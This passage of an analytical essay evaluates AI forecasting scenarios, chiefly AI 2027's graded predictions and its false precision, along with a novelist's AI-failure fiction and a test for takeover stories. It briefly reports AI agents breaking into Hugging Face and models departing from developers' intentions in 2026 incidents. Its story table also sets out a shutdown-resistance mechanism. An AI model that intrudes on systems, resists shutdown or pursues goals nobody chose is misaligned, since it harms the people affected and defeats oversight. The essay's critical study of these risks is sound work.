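The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, has graded its own scenario twice, mainly by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace it predicted. At 75% of the predicted pace, for example, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 16 months in reality. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

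| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software faults by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| AI companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was two months at most |
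| China's best models are about six months behind | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |

This is a respectable record for a detailed forecast, especially as some of the events seemed far-fetched in 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that worked on the timelines, had expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. In the timeline forecast published with the scenario, it predicted that AI would take about three times longer to surpass the best programmers than the other forecasters expected. A year after publication, a FutureSearch forecaster found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close to our reality".

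The improvement between February and August is less impressive than it looks, because the second grading left out some older predictions, including the software test in the first row of the table. The February figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging across categories of prediction gave a pace between 58% and 66%, while averaging across individual predictions gave 75%. To its credit, the project explained why it preferred the lower figure. *AI 2027 Tracker* offers an outside check, with a page of evidence for and against each prediction, but it isn't fully independent because it partly calibrates its ratings against the project's own grades.

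*AI 2027* predicted that training AI to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. In the February grading, the graders agreed that AI was helping human hackers a great deal, but they weren't sure how well it could hack on its own. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which settled the question.

None of this is strong evidence about the takeover. The predictions anyone can grade so far are about things like revenue, test scores and the race between companies, and a forecaster could get all of them right and still be wrong about whether people will lose control. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is encouraging in the same limited way. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten wrote that the 2021 scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years, but he also helped to write *AI 2027*,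 so his opinion isn't neutral.

### False precision

A scenario that dates every event to the month can make its writers seem more certain than they are. The title *AI 2027* caused this confusion. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were somewhat later. They had also mistakenly published a graph that showed faster progress than their model implied. By February 2026, the length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace in the graph but 104% of the pace in the model, so the forecast looked much less accurate to people who judged it by the graph.

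The method they published in August relies heavily on guesswork. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that uplift was then 2, that uplift minus one would double every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once uplift reached 20. Uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. That gives a date around May 2028.

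Other plausible inputs give very different dates. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, which brings the date forward to late 2027. If uplift is only 1.04 today, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo finds believable, and still doubles every five months, the date moves to 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that three different methods gave him nearly the same answer. But he guessed the inputs for all of them, and the three forecasters admit they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views".

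His published forecasts got later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Between the start of 2026 and April, his median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A forecaster should change his mind when the evidence changes, but a reader who remembers only "2027" will miss every revision. Other people's expectations have moved closer to his. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

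Some readers had the opposite complaint, that parts of the scenario were too vague to grade. One objected that the project had judged the race between American companies without saying which company was ahead. The same reader pointed out that updating models "frequently," as developers do in the scenario, could mean every day or every few months. Removing the dates would make mistakes harder to notice, so the best remedy for false precision is to publish the range of uncertainty beside each date.

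A scenario can also test a policy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes how governments might delay superintelligence. On a podcast, Lawfare asked Kokotajlo about "scenario scrutiny", the practice of writing out how a policy would unfold to see where it might fail. A scenario for a plan that relies on inspecting data centres, for example, has to include somebody refusing to let the inspectors in.

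Kokotajlo's appearance before the Senate shows that scenario writers have reached lawmakers, but not that they have changed the law. Unlike a scenario, his testimony could also draw on a real event, the Hugging Face attack. He told senators that companies that automated their research could have groups of agents hundreds of times larger.

### A novelist changes his method

Karl Olsberg is the pen name of a German novelist with more than 50 books. His first, *Das System* (2007), was about an AI out of control and became a national bestseller. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Olsberg admits that when he wrote it he "had no idea how an AI could really get out of control".

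Olsberg later took part in AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to do research on AI risk, and came to expect advanced AI much sooner. He then wrote *Virtua*, in which a psychologist joins a Berlin technology company that is racing to build the first artificial general intelligence. The managers trust their AI more than they have reason to, and the head of the safety team goes missing. Olsberg shared a draft on the forum and revised it in response to readers' comments. He also planned a camp project to write realistic, detailed stories about how AI could fail.

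Olsberg thinks *Virtua* is probably his most realistic novel about AI. He may be right, though nobody has tested this. A novelist who consults safety researchers could also repeat their mistakes. But he now begins by asking how the failure would happen, much as Lasker and Parkes did when they asked Ware about the telephone line.

### A test for any story

Readers and officials can test a story by asking what mechanism it proposes, what it predicts and what evidence would count against it. The table lists the answers for five stories.

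| Story | Mechanism | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | Officers leave a military computer connected to a telephone line | An outsider who finds the number can get in | An inspection finds no open lines |
| *The Terminator* | A weapons network becomes self-aware and sees people as a threat | War follows at once | Hardly anything, because the film gives no earlier signs to check |
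| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* | Each attempt to disable a system trains it to resist the next one | Repeated tests make it harder to shut down | Systems tested this way remain just as easy to stop |
| *AI 2027* | AI speeds up the research that produces better AI | Coding and research accelerate on a stated schedule | AI writes nearly all the code, but research gets no faster |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Training gives a superintelligent AI goals that nobody chose | Human extinction, by an unknown route | Developers can reliably give AI the goals they intend, even in unfamiliar situations |

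This test measures only whether a story's claims can be checked, so a story can do well on it and still be wrong. *WarGames* does best because Vessey could get an answer within a week. *The Terminator* does worst. The series set its nuclear war in 1997, and when that date passed, the third film postponed the war. A film series can reasonably do that, but a forecaster who did it without explanation would lose credibility.

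The questions work better on single steps than on whole plots. As the five-step example showed, a long story can be unlikely even when each step is plausible, but one of those steps may still deserve urgent attention. Reagan asked Vessey about the break-in, which experts could check and the government could do something about, rather than whether a teenager would nearly start a nuclear war.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the hardest case, because if its main prediction came true, nobody would be left to learn from it. Governments would have to check the earlier steps, such as whether models keep to their developers' intentions in situations their training didn't cover. Today's models can provide some evidence on that, and several of them departed from those intentions in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.
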